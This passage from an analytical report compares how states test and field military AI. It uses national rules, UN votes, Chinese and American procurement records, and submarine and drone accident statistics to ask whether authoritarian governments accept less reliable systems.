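In 2018, Russian military researchers reported that the Uran-9, a remote-controlled armed ground vehicle, had performed badly in Syria. It repeatedly lost contact with its operators and had problems with its gun and sensors. The army accepted it for service in early 2019. The makers may have fixed some of the faults by then, but no emergency required Russia to accept the vehicle so soon. The military's own researchers presented the criticism at a conference, which suggests that authoritarian states do not always hide bad results.

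The war in Ukraine has made Russia's choices harder to interpret since 2022. Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia was using a strike drone, the V2U, that could find and select targets on its own. The claim comes from Russia's enemy and doesn't establish how often the drone chose correctly or how Russia had tested it. If true, it suggests that Russia will let software choose targets in combat, whatever Russia means by trusted AI.

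The war in Ukraine is a useful comparison because an authoritarian state and a democracy are fighting on the same front with similar drones. Black and colleagues observe that both sides quickly copied each other's tactics with commercial drones, and Ukraine too uses AI to guide drones in their final approach. The pressure of the war seems to push both armies towards the same methods, whereas their practices should differ widely if type of government mattered most.

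The comparison is imperfect because Ukraine is fighting for its survival and Russia is not. Russia therefore probably loses less by waiting, so if it tested as little as Ukraine, it would be giving less weight to harm. Checking whether it does would require Russian approval times to compare with Ukraine's two weeks for many drones, but Russia has not published comparable figures.

### Misjudging a rival's standards

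Governments can't see each other's testing clearly, and they may misjudge their rivals in a consistent direction. Black and colleagues found some evidence that competing states tend to overstate their rivals' progress in fielding military AI. States may also assume that rivals are more willing to reduce human control than those rivals are. The finding comes from a four-week study that drew on about 200 publications and more than 50 interviews. It describes how states tend to think but doesn't measure how far they are wrong.

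Bresnick found that American officials and industry leaders worried that China might overtake the United States in military AI, while most of the Chinese experts he studied thought China was behind.

A likely reason is that officials know their own side's delays in detail but see mainly the other side's announcements and prototypes. An American planner, for example, might know that a drone swarm at home is stuck in a budget dispute but see a Chinese swarm only in a promotional video. Some of what officials see is exaggerated, and they may take it literally. Outside observers also find it very hard to tell how much a weapon does by itself, and its owner can change that with a software update.

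Even if a rival does have lower standards, it may not gain by them. Black and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the common claim that Western armies handicap themselves in military AI. First, rivals may not deploy AI in fundamentally different ways. Second, lower ethical standards do not necessarily bring a decisive advantage, especially over a long period in which a state needs to keep its legitimacy at home and abroad. Third, an opponent may be able to counter a less ethical use of AI by other means, such as attacking the sensors and command networks on which the AI depends.

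The second doubt is even stronger for reliability than for ethics. Ignoring the law might give a state some advantage on the battlefield, but accepting a recogniser that cheap decoys can fool mostly gives it a worse weapon. Also, according to the study, the first army to use a disruptive technology has often not been the one that benefited most, because others learned from its mistakes.

A false belief about a rival can still shorten testing on both sides. Suppose two states each test for 4.6 months with a cost of delay, d, of 1, and each state's d rises by 0.5 for every month below 4.6 that it thinks its rival tests. Nothing changes if both judge correctly, but if each underestimates the other's testing by a month, each puts d at 1.5 and cuts its own testing to 3.8 months. Each then sees that the other has cut back, again underestimates its testing by a month, and cuts further. They settle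 at 2.9 months, and the failure probability at fielding rises from 2% to 4.7%.

This invented example shows how an error of one month can lead both states to give up 1.7 months of testing, even though neither set out to test less than the other. One way to make the first error is to assume that a government must be reckless because it is authoritarian.

Black and colleagues advise Britain to acquire a "60–80 per cent solution" quickly and improve it with feedback from users. This can work if early failures do little harm and users report them. Their advice also shows that proposing to field an unfinished system is respectable in a democracy.

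### How much the type of government explains

Democracies differ from each other about as much as they are usually said to differ from dictatorships, so knowing that a state holds elections would not help much in predicting how cautious it would be. The Pentagon cut its weapons-testing office in peacetime, Ukraine promises decisions on new drones within 10 days, and Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name produced by the Lavender targeting system. Britain, by contrast, kept helicopters in hangars for years because it lacked evidence that their software was safe.

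War explains the Ukrainian case better than type of government does, and domestic politics explains much of the American one. We have too little evidence from China and Russia to show that either accepts a higher failure rate than democracies in similar circumstances. The idea that authoritarian states knowingly accept less reliable systems looks weak, because their armies want weapons that work and some of their own experts have complained about unreliable ones.

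The argument is stronger for civilian harm, since neither the fear of losing control nor the wish to win gives a ruler much reason to protect foreigners. But the number of bystander deaths Israel reportedly allowed suggests that courts, elections and a free press don't guarantee that protection.

Type of government probably matters most after a system has entered service. In the United States, government auditors reported publicly on the effects of cutting jobs at the test office, and in Israel officers told journalists about Lavender. Congress can restore the jobs, and Israeli or foreign critics can press the army to change its rules. Chinese and Russian citizens have far fewer ways to learn of a faulty weapon or to make their government withdraw it. A democracy may field equally poor systems but correct them sooner, though only if someone with the power to act cares about the exposed failures.

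## Measuring the difference from published rules, declarations and votes

Detailed evidence on how states field military AI exists for only a handful of countries, but published documents cover far more. Most governments have voted on military AI at the United Nations, dozens have endorsed international declarations, and a few defence ministries have published their own rules. Researchers can compare these documents by coding them, which means answering the same questions about each one.

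No document directly shows how much delay or expense a state would accept for safety. National rules come closest, because they are instructions to the people who buy and test systems.

### Six questions about a rule

A coding scheme should cover the points where a hurried project could most easily cut its testing:

- Is the rule binding?
- Who has to approve the system?
- Do people other than its developers test it?
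- Does the rule state how good the system must be?
- Who may waive a requirement?
- Does an update trigger new tests?

For each question, a coder could give 2 points for a clear and compulsory requirement, 1 for a partial or recommended one, and 0 if the rule leaves the matter open. A rule on waivers would get 2 points if only a named official outside the project can grant one. If the text is secret, the coder should record the answer as unknown, not 0. Two people should code each text separately, because they may disagree about what words such as "appropriate" require.

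The table applies these questions to rules from Britain, India, Japan and NATO.

| Question | Britain: JSP 936 (2024) | India: ETAI framework (2024) | Japan: defence ministry guideline (2025) | NATO: principles of responsible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes, where the text uses "must" | Guidelines | Guideline for research and development | Political commitment |
| Who approves? | Depends on risk, up to ministers | Not in the official summary | Ministry reviewers, with stricter review for high-risk systems | Left to members |
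| Independent testing? | Separate verification team | Not in the official summary | Ministry reviews the project's evidence | National or NATO certification |
| Threshold stated? | Each project sets its own | Not in the official summary | No common figure | No |
| Who may waive? | Risk assessment needed, but no official named | Not in the official summary | Not specified | Left to members |
| New tests after updates? | Yes, for old and new behaviour | Not in the official summary | Mostly outside its scope | Assurance throughout a system's life |

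### What the British rules require

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) covers systems from target recognition to language models for personnel departments. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff apply as far as possible. It says teams "must" keep separate data for training a model, testing it during development and verifying it afterwards, but only that they "should" collect the verification data separately where possible. If all three sets come from the same clear-weather footage, even an independent team will miss a problem with fog.

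Under JSP 936, contracts "should" consider access to data and algorithms, but this is not compulsory. A project could therefore repeat the Chinook buyers' failure to obtain access to source code without breaking a compulsory rule.

The level of approval depends on how the project rates its ethical risk. A command or similar organisation can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a body that oversees the whole of defence, and severe and critical ones go to the second permanent secretary (a senior civil servant) or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating uses the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. Suppose a recogniser picks the wrong vehicle 5% of the time and its operator is supposed to catch nine in ten of these mistakes. The rating would then use a remaining risk of 0.5%. If hurried operators catch only half the mistakes, the actual risk is 2.5%,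 and the project may have gone to too junior an official.

JSP 936 has no general scale of dependability. Each project must set performance targets and show that it meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Where AI replaces a person or an older system, the project may be able to argue that the new system is at least as good. Two projects could therefore both comply, one after 29 trials without a failure and the other after 2,995, if each could justify its choice.

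Teams that can't meet a requirement may "tailor" the rules. They must assess and manage the extra risk, but the tailoring provision doesn't name an official who has to agree. In the cover note, the ministry calls the directive an "ideal end state" because many of the tools it needs are still in development. Projects also face pressure to finish quickly. Goussac and Boulanin note that a 2024 reform limited equipment programmes to five years and digital ones to three, but left unclear how the commitments on responsible AI fit in.

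The rules are stricter on updates. A team that retrains a model must test the model's existing behaviour as well as anything new. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

I would give JSP 936 9 points out of 12. It earns full marks for being binding, for setting approval levels and for requiring retesting, and 1 point for each of the other three criteria. It gets only 1 for independent testing because the verification team can belong to the same organisation as the developers.

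### India, Japan and Europe

India launched its framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024) describes it as part of a plan to bring trustworthy AI into critical defence operations. According to the government's IndiaAI site, General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff, argued at the launch that recent wars had made the need for such AI urgent. Like the earlier American policy on responsible AI, the framework presents trust as a condition for using AI more widely.

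India also has a Defence AI Council and a project agency to guide adoption. Gowri (2026) still proposes that India set up comprehensive regulatory mechanisms for defence AI, which suggests that the existing bodies and guidelines leave gaps.

In June 2025, Japan's defence ministry published a guideline that divides AI-equipped systems into high-risk and low-risk groups according to how much the AI influences a weapon's destructive effect. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review as well as a technical one, which gives reviewers a chance to stop a bad design before anyone has spent much money on it. The ministry also intends to rule out lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement. But the guideline is for research and development, so we can infer little from it about how much testing Japan would require after updating a system in service.

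NATO's members have agreed that AI should be reliable and that systems should be tested and assured throughout their lives, through NATO or national certification. Each government decides what that means in practice. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is developing a certification standard for responsible AI. If that standard included error rates, and members had to meet them before fielding a system, it could set common thresholds for all 32 members.

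The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military purposes, so it would be a mistake to score EU members higher for having a strict AI law. The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI in defence advises governments but does not bind them.

### Nearly everyone promises reliability

Goussac and Boulanin compared the principles in nine documents from 2019 to 2025. The documents include national texts from France, the United States, Britain and Japan, NATO's revised AI strategy, a European Parliament resolution and the outcomes of international meetings. Reliability, safety and security are among the principles in eight of the nine.

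The comparison treats safety, reliability and assurance as a single principle, so it doesn't show whether a government promised weapons that hit their targets or weapons that spare civilians. A document can also omit a principle simply because of how it was drafted. Only five of the documents list lawfulness, although the laws of war bind every state. Britain, for example, deals with legal compliance separately from its five ethical principles.

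Very few documents state how much reliability is enough. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols, which suggests that most do not already do so. A state could set a standard in one sentence, for instance by requiring tests to show with 95% confidence that a target-recognition system mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target less than once in 1,000 encounters.

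Governments have a reason to keep some of these figures secret, since an enemy who knows a drone's hit rate can plan better defences. But the hit rate the German army expects of its loitering munitions is already public. Publishing a limit on mistaken attacks on civilian vehicles would probably help an enemy less than publishing a hit rate, although it might encourage the enemy to disguise its vehicles as civilian ones.

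### The Political Declaration and three summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, Japan, Israel and Ukraine, but not China, Russia or India. The declaration calls for "appropriate and rigorous" testing of safety, security and effectiveness throughout a system's life. It also calls on states to check that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning or updating.

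The declaration is not legally binding, sets no thresholds and creates no body to check compliance. Ukraine and Israel endorsed it, although both loosened their checks when they went to war. Either government could argue that its checks were appropriate in wartime, so we can infer very little from an endorsement about how long a state will test its systems.

Three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced a second set of endorsements:

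| Summit | Outcome | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | General call to action | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More specific Blueprint for Action | About 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Declaration with 20 principles | 35 of the 85 countries attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

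The drop in endorsements between 2024 and 2026 may mean that governments became less interested in safety, but there are other explanations. The texts became more specific, so endorsing one meant promising more. Several delegates at A Coruña also said that bad relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign.

China declined to endorse the 2024 blueprint at the Seoul summit and gave little public explanation. One passage of the blueprint covered human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, in a bilateral meeting, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control such decisions. A researcher who coded China's position from the summit alone would have got its view on nuclear control wrong.

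### What the General Assembly voted on

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed it, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. When the sponsors introduced a new version in 2025, the Dutch delegate said that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still developing their national approaches, according to a UN transcript. The Assembly adopted that version in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Israel and Burundi joined Russia and North Korea in voting against it, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

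The resolution's main practical step was to arrange informal talks. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the talks, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, were the first UN gathering of their kind. A state could support such talks without testing its drones more thoroughly.

The United States had voted for the 2024 version of the resolution (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In its *Explanation of vote* the following year, it objected to the UN as the forum, saying it would reject any UN effort to control AI but welcomed talks elsewhere. It warned that the resolution could lead to a global regime that violated national sovereignty and stifled innovation. It also called itself the "gold standard" for using AI, citing its policies on autonomous weapons and ethics.

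An objection to the UN can't fully explain the change in American votes and endorsements. Two months later, the United States also declined to endorse the outcome of the A Coruña summit, which was held outside the UN. By then it had also cut the office that oversees its weapons tests. Because the same administration changed the country's position and reduced its testing capacity, a change in a state's position may be more informative than the position itself, but one country's example is weak evidence for that.

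### Votes about the sponsor, the forum or nuclear weapons

In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, voted on a resolution about the non-military use of AI. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that Russia proposed it. The text would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the resolution passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected.

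Russia had opposed UN talks on military AI but sponsored a UN role in civilian AI. No EU member had opposed the military talks or abstained, yet the EU objected to Russia's civilian text. The subjects differ, and the EU may have disliked particular passages, but a text's sponsor and scope seem to matter at least as much as any general view about AI. The United States objected to both the military talks and Russia's text, which is consistent with its stated dislike of UN control.

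Another resolution in December 2025 demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents included Britain, France, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea. Britain, France and the United States had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their votes don't show that they want to automate those decisions. More likely, they did not want the Assembly making demands about their arsenals. The resolution also tied human control to the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons, which may have made it harder for them to accept.

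Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against, although none of them has nuclear weapons. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, observes that some allies of nuclear-armed states opposed the text or abstained. A state's alliances probably predict its vote on this resolution better than its test ranges do.

Even when states vote sincerely, a vote may distinguish very few of them. Two states picked at random from the 177 that voted on the military AI resolution have only an 11% chance of having voted differently. For the nuclear resolution the chance is 46%, but much of that division is about nuclear weapons and alliances. A resolution asking states to publish their error rates would divide them on a more useful question, though it would presumably get fewer votes.

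Governments' written explanations contain more information than their votes. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) summarises the submissions that states sent after the first resolution. Researchers could code such submissions for whether a government discusses testing, civilian harm or the choice of forum, though this would measure only what diplomats chose to tell other governments.

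### Strict rules on paper

A ministry can also write strict rules and not follow them. The United States had detailed policies on autonomous weapons and responsible AI when it cut its testing staff, so a researcher who scored only those policies in 2025 would have missed the cut.

There is some evidence that the UK Ministry of Defence is carrying out JSP 936. Its major organisations have all appointed their senior officers for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal. They must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. But an appointed officer may have too little money or authority to delay a project. *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) records a warning that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets need to cover training, skills and technical assurance. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn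 and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of implementing JSP 936.

To find out whether the rules affect decisions, outsiders would need to know how many project teams asked to tailor a requirement, how many the ministry refused, and how often it withdrew a system. They would learn much more from these figures than from another set of principles, and the ministry could publish the totals without naming any weapon.

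Secrecy also makes it harder to compare states. The second part of JSP 936 includes a toolkit for assessing ethical risk that is not currently public, according to AI Knowledge Tree, a tool developed with the British defence laboratory Dstl. Outsiders can therefore see who must approve a critical risk but not exactly how a project decides that a risk is critical. China's rules on testing equipment pose a similar problem.

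Rules that a state keeps secret may still be strong. The official summary of India's framework answers only one of the six questions, earning India 1 point for having guidelines. Each of the other five could score from 0 to 2, so India's true score is between 1 and 11. Britain's 9 falls within that range, so nobody can rank the two from published texts. Counting each unknown as 0 would put India far below Britain, but most of that gap would come from how much each government publishes.

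## Measuring the difference from procurement, testing and accident records

Even governments that reveal little about their rules buy equipment, test some of it and lose some of it in accidents. Records of these events come closer than published rules to showing what a military gave up for safety. They can also show whether a ministry follows its own rules. They can't distinguish a state that is in a hurry from one that gives little weight to harm, because a state's conduct reveals only how much it values speed relative to avoiding harm.

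Six indicators are worth collecting:

| Indicator | What it captures | Who publishes it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months from requirement to fielding | How long a military waits for a system | American auditors, for major programmes | Funding, design and manufacture can take up most of the time |
| Share of budget and staff spent on testing | Effort put into gathering evidence | The Pentagon's test office, occasionally | The same trial is a large share of a cheap programme and a small share of an expensive one |
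| Accuracy demanded in tenders | The error rate a buyer says it will accept | Militaries that post tenders openly, including China's | The buyer may never check the figure |
| Waivers granted | How often officials set a rule aside | Almost nobody, on a regular basis | Lax rules need few waivers |
| Systems delayed or withdrawn after failed tests | Whether bad results change decisions | American and British auditors | Weak tests find few faults |
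| Accident rates | Harm that actually occurred | American military safety centres; elsewhere mostly news of single accidents | Accidents are few, and hours of use are often secret |

### Time, money and failed tests in American records

Major American weapon programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Testing accounts for only part of that time, so the figure isn't a sign of great caution. The average also depends on optimistic forecasts, since several programmes have postponed earlier milestones without moving their delivery dates. GAO expects it to rise.

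How quick a programme appears also depends on the start and end dates used. Of 40 programmes that joined the Pentagon's fast-track route between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology, and some have finished that route without producing anything troops could use. A researcher who timed only the fast-track phase would record these as quick programmes. Measuring from the first complete prototype to the decision to field would be better.

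The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2011), reviewed 76 programmes and found that operational testing, in which ordinary troops try a system in realistic conditions, added only 0.65% to acquisition costs on average. Only seven programmes spent more than about 1.5%, and the share was high mainly because the programme itself was cheap. A $2 million trial is 4% of the cost of a $50 million drone programme but 0.1% of the cost of a $2 billion aircraft programme.

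A fall in testing's share of spending doesn't always mean that a military is getting less evidence. In 2004 the head of the US Navy set a goal of cutting test costs by 20%, and the navy's test command set up working groups to find savings, according to CNA. If the groups removed duplicate trials, the navy learned as much for less money. Staff numbers are similarly ambiguous, as the recent cuts to the Pentagon's test office showed.

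Delays are more informative if we know their causes. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* uses five categories: manufacturing, funding and scheduling, faults found in development trials, faults found in operational trials, and trouble running the trials. The F-35 fighter's three-year delay in reaching full production falls under three of them. J. Michael Gilmore, who then headed the office, found that programmes were more likely to be late because of problems uncovered by tests than because of the testing itself. He had an interest in defending his office, but outside auditors reached a compatible conclusion. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) found that oversight of operational tests had led to few serious disputes and limited increases in cost and time.

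For this purpose, a delay matters most when testers found a fault and the military waited for a repair. Researchers could use the same five categories for other countries if those countries published the reasons for their delays.

Waivers are harder to count. The National Academies explain that, by law, a major American programme may not go beyond low-rate production until operational testing is complete, so in principle each exception should leave a record. But a programme that is exempt from a rule needs no waiver. *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, by the American watchdog group POGO, warned that new management rules for missile defence, combined with a rush to deploy by 2004, made it more likely that a flawed system would enter service before operational testing was finished. A count of waivers could miss a case like this. Such a count is useful only alongside the number of rules that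 applied and the number of requests that officials refused.

Test failure rates are similarly hard to interpret. *Cost of Unsuitability*, by Lo, Balaban and colleagues, reports that American testers judged 36 of 136 systems (26%) operationally unsuitable between 1984 and 2006. A country that failed only 5% of its systems might build better weapons or run easier tests, and we couldn't tell which from the percentage alone.

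Researchers should record the decision to buy a system separately from the decision to field it, and looking at what happens after a failure helps show the difference. The US Army's contractor produced nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets in two versions that did not meet soldiers' needs. GAO reports that the headsets will go into storage, with some perhaps used for testing. The Army was careful about what it gave to troops, but it had paid for thousands of headsets before it found out whether they were good enough.

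### What Chinese procurement notices contain

The best use of procurement records so far has been to study China. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has collected thousands of notices in which Chinese military buyers ask for bids or announce winners.

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) began with 66,207 notices from 30 March to 1 December 2020. They included 18,354 public contract awards for equipment, of which 523 contained at least one of 14 keywords, such as "intelligent" or "unmanned". The researchers removed 180 that had no clear connection to AI, such as contracts for automatic drilling equipment, leaving 343, or 1.9% of the public awards. About a third of these were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, and nearly a fifth were for intelligence and surveillance.

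The researchers sorted the contracts by use and checked their labels with an AI research assistant. Its labels matched theirs half the time at first, and 62% of the time after they reviewed the disagreements. Coders would probably find it even harder to agree on whether an acceptance test was demanding.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, used keywords and a language model to find 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The 2,090 with a stated price totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. State-owned firms and research institutes with old ties to the military were still the biggest suppliers, but of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that declared no state ownership. The sample also includes test and evaluation technology, and counting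 those purchases each year would give a rough idea of whether the PLA is investing more in testing.

Requests for proposals describe what a buyer wants in more detail than award notices do. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 from the same two years, used a language model to translate them, and read a large subset themselves. Many requests gave suppliers only three to six months to finish. These deadlines aren't comparable to the American average of 12 years, because none of the Chinese requests was for a major weapon system and many seem to have been for small experiments. The PLA might also follow a four-month prototype with two years of trials, or with none.

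The requests occasionally state how accurate a system must be. The examples Probasco and colleagues give are for surveillance cameras. Some requests specified an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and up to 97% accuracy in identifying a face turned 60 degrees to the side. The second figure sets no minimum, because it is qualified by "up to". If the first refers to false matches, a tester would need about 30 million independent comparisons without an error to confirm it with 95% confidence. Photographs of roughly 7,750 people would provide that many pairs, though the pairs would not be independent. A similar check on a missile's target recogniser would be far harder, since nobody has millions of realistic battlefield encounters to replay.

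Award notices contain even less. CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* lists ten fields for each of the 343 contracts, including the buyer, supplier and price, but none covers accuracy, testing or acceptance. Anyone can search the full text of the notices for such terms, but CSET found very little technical detail in them, and the PLA had blanked out parts of some. CSET's studies therefore show much about what the PLA wants and who supplies it, but very little about the evidence it demands before fielding a system.

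Later notices have the same limitation. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe requests from 2025 for commercial language models, including one to help control groups of uncrewed vehicles. They say the documents don't support comprehensive claims about which systems the PLA has adopted.

In February 2026 the PLA banned the IT firm 100 Trust from military contracts for a year because it had submitted falsified bidding documents, according to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026). The firm had won some of the PLA's largest contracts for integrating models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The ban suggests that the PLA checks at least some of its suppliers' paperwork. It also shows why an accuracy figure in a tender can't be treated as the accuracy of the delivered system.

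### Coding American tenders the same way

A CSET study updated in September 2023 compared American and Chinese military purchases by sorting 300 American and 119 Chinese AI contracts from April to November 2020 into the same seven uses. Both militaries gave similar attention to similar applications, especially autonomous vehicles and surveillance. CSET's earlier study had found 343 Chinese contracts from the same months, so the count depends heavily on the rules for including a contract. CSET also cautioned that the pandemic had disrupted purchasing and that the two procurement systems are very different.

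Comparing demands for safety would be harder. American award records usually describe a purchase only briefly. CSET's *Tracking Industry in Government Contracts* found 806 federal contracts that explicitly mention AI or machine learning, but warns that such a search misses purchases where AI is only one component. Solicitations on the government's contracting website are more useful because they often include a statement of work and terms for inspection. But the military restricts access to some attachments, and it makes some purchases through agreements that are exempt from many of the usual contracting rules.

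Researchers could code some American tenders in the same way, provided they compared similar purchases. They might begin with systems that both militaries buy openly and in the same price range, such as facial recognition for base gates or cameras that detect small drones. For each tender, they could record whether it includes an error rate, who supplies the test data, who runs the acceptance test and whether the supplier gets paid if the system fails. This would be a fair comparison of how the two militaries buy these systems, but much weaker evidence about strike drones, which both buy with more secrecy.

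### Submarine safety after Thresher

Submarines have a much longer record than AI. The American submarine Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The navy's investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the shipyard had tested 145 of about 3,000 such joints with ultrasound, and only where this would not delay the ship. About 14% of those tested were below standard, which suggests that more than 400 of the joints on board could have been faulty.

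That December the navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme to certify that a submarine can keep water out and recover if some gets in. For each critical part, the builder has to provide "objective quality evidence", meaning records of measurements or tests that somebody else can verify. The navy also limited existing submarines to shallower depths until it had checked them. It accepted higher costs, longer overhauls and worse performance in return for a lower risk of flooding, the kind of trade that safety sensitivity describes.

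Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It has lost one at sea since then, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. The navy had postponed Scorpion's full SUBSAFE work to keep it available for operations. Losses had already become rarer before SUBSAFE. The navy lost three submarines between the end of the Second World War and 1963, including Thresher. At that postwar rate, it would have lost about ten more by now. Luck is very unlikely to explain the improvement, though better technology probably explains some of it.

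The Soviet record is worse than the American one. From 1964 to 1991 the Soviet Union lost three nuclear submarines at sea: K-8 in 1970, K-219 in 1986 and Komsomolets in 1989. Another, K-429, sank in shallow water in 1983 during a test dive with a hastily assembled crew. Soviet submarines also had reactor accidents, including one on K-27 in 1968 and one on K-431 in 1985 that killed ten people. The US Navy says it has never had a reactor accident.

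Soviet priorities explain some of this. The missile submarine K-19, which the Soviet Union built in a hurry to match the Americans, went to sea without a backup cooling system for its reactors. When the cooling failed in 1961, sailors received fatal doses of radiation while improvising one. But other explanations also have some force:

- **Technology.** Komsomolets had a titanium hull and could dive far deeper than any American combat submarine. Designs this ambitious are riskier even when their builders are just as careful.
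- **Money.** The Soviet Union built a large fleet of many different types, and its repair yards struggled to maintain them.
- **Pace of operations.** Soviet submarines generally spent less time at sea than American ones. This makes the Soviet record worse for each day at sea, although it also gave crews less practice.

SUBSAFE itself explains less of the contrast than one might expect, because it deals with flooding and all three Soviet losses at sea began with a fire or an explosion.

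The losses are also very few. The United States lost one nuclear submarine between 1964 and 1991, and the Soviet Union lost three. If both fleets had been equally safe and had spent the same time at sea, there would still have been a 31% chance that at least three of the four losses were Soviet. If Soviet submarines accounted for only a third of the combined time at sea, that chance would fall to 11%. The reactor accidents and cases like K-19 make a real difference in safety much more likely than those figures alone would, but they don't show how much of the difference came from priorities.

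The change within the US Navy is better evidence about priorities. The Navy had the same main rival and much the same fleet in 1964 as in early 1963, but it now accepted delays for the sake of safety. Earlier, it had checked Thresher's joints only where doing so would cause no delay.

### Comparing two accident rates

Suppose two states fly similar AI-guided drones and publish every loss caused by a malfunction. The first loses four drones in 200,000 flying hours and the second loses three in 50,000.

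| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 4 | 3 |
| Flying hours | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Losses per 100,000 hours | 2 | 6 |
| 95% interval | 0.5 to 5.1 | 1.2 to 17.5 |

The second state's rate is three times as high, but both rates are very uncertain. The lower end of the first interval is the true rate at which four or more losses would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which four or fewer losses would happen just as rarely. The intervals overlap widely, so the two states' drones could be equally safe.

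Overlapping intervals don't prove that the rates are the same. A more direct test starts by assuming that the drones were equally safe. Each of the seven losses would then have a one in five chance of being the second state's, because it flew a fifth of the hours, and the chance of it having at least three of the seven would be about 15%. If both states flew three times as many hours and had three times as many losses, the chance of the second state having at least nine of the 21 would be 1.4%, and we could be fairly confident that its drones crashed more often per hour.

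Militaries may rarely collect that many comparable flying hours, because software updates make older hours less relevant, as they do older trials. Definitions of an accident also vary. The American services classify accidents partly by the cost of the damage, so the crash of a cheap drone may not count as serious. If a drone flies perfectly but hits the wrong vehicle, the strike may not count as an accident.

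Even a clear difference in rates would not be enough to show that the two states have different priorities, because the second state might fly in worse weather, face more jamming or have less experienced crews.

### What secrecy adds

More data reduces the uncertainty that comes from chance, but it doesn't correct for hidden accidents. Suppose two states each lose six drones per 100,000 flight hours, or 12 over 200,000 hours. One reports all 12 and the other reports four, so the secretive state appears three times as safe. If both keep flying and reporting in the same way, the confidence intervals around their rates will narrow and the false difference will look increasingly certain.

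Hidden flying hours also make loss rates harder to estimate. If we knew only that the second state in the table had flown between 25,000 and 100,000 hours, the interval for its loss rate would run from 0.6 to 35 losses per 100,000 hours. That range is too wide to support any conclusion about how careful the state is.

Procurement records have gaps where they matter most. In CSET's 2020 collection, the PLA classified about one in eight contract awards as confidential or secret. It did the same for more than half of the notices that set out requirements, where one would most expect to find an accuracy figure.

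Public records can also disappear. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and the researchers did not cite individual documents because of their sensitivity. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not verify all of the Chinese tenders behind a report from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. The commentary on 100 Trust warns that China may close off military procurement data, as it has already done with some company and court records.

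Democracies also hide information about accidents. The Soviet Union concealed the K-19 disaster for decades, but the US Navy also withheld most of its Thresher investigation until a court ordered it in 2020 to start releasing the documents. The Navy could not have hidden the loss of Thresher, because 129 families were waiting for news. A military can much more easily conceal that a target-recognition system selected the wrong vehicle, and it may not even know that the error occurred.

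Ranking states by their published accidents therefore tends to favor those that publish least. One partial remedy, as with secret rules, is to give each state a range that allows for unreported losses and unknown operating hours. Today, few pairs of states would have ranges far enough apart to rank.

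## Measuring the difference by asking officials to choose

In a survey, researchers can describe the same threat, deadline and failure rate to officials from many countries and compare their answers, whereas they can't control how urgent a real purchase was. The drawback is that officials face no consequences for a bad choice on a questionnaire.

### Three purchases in two months

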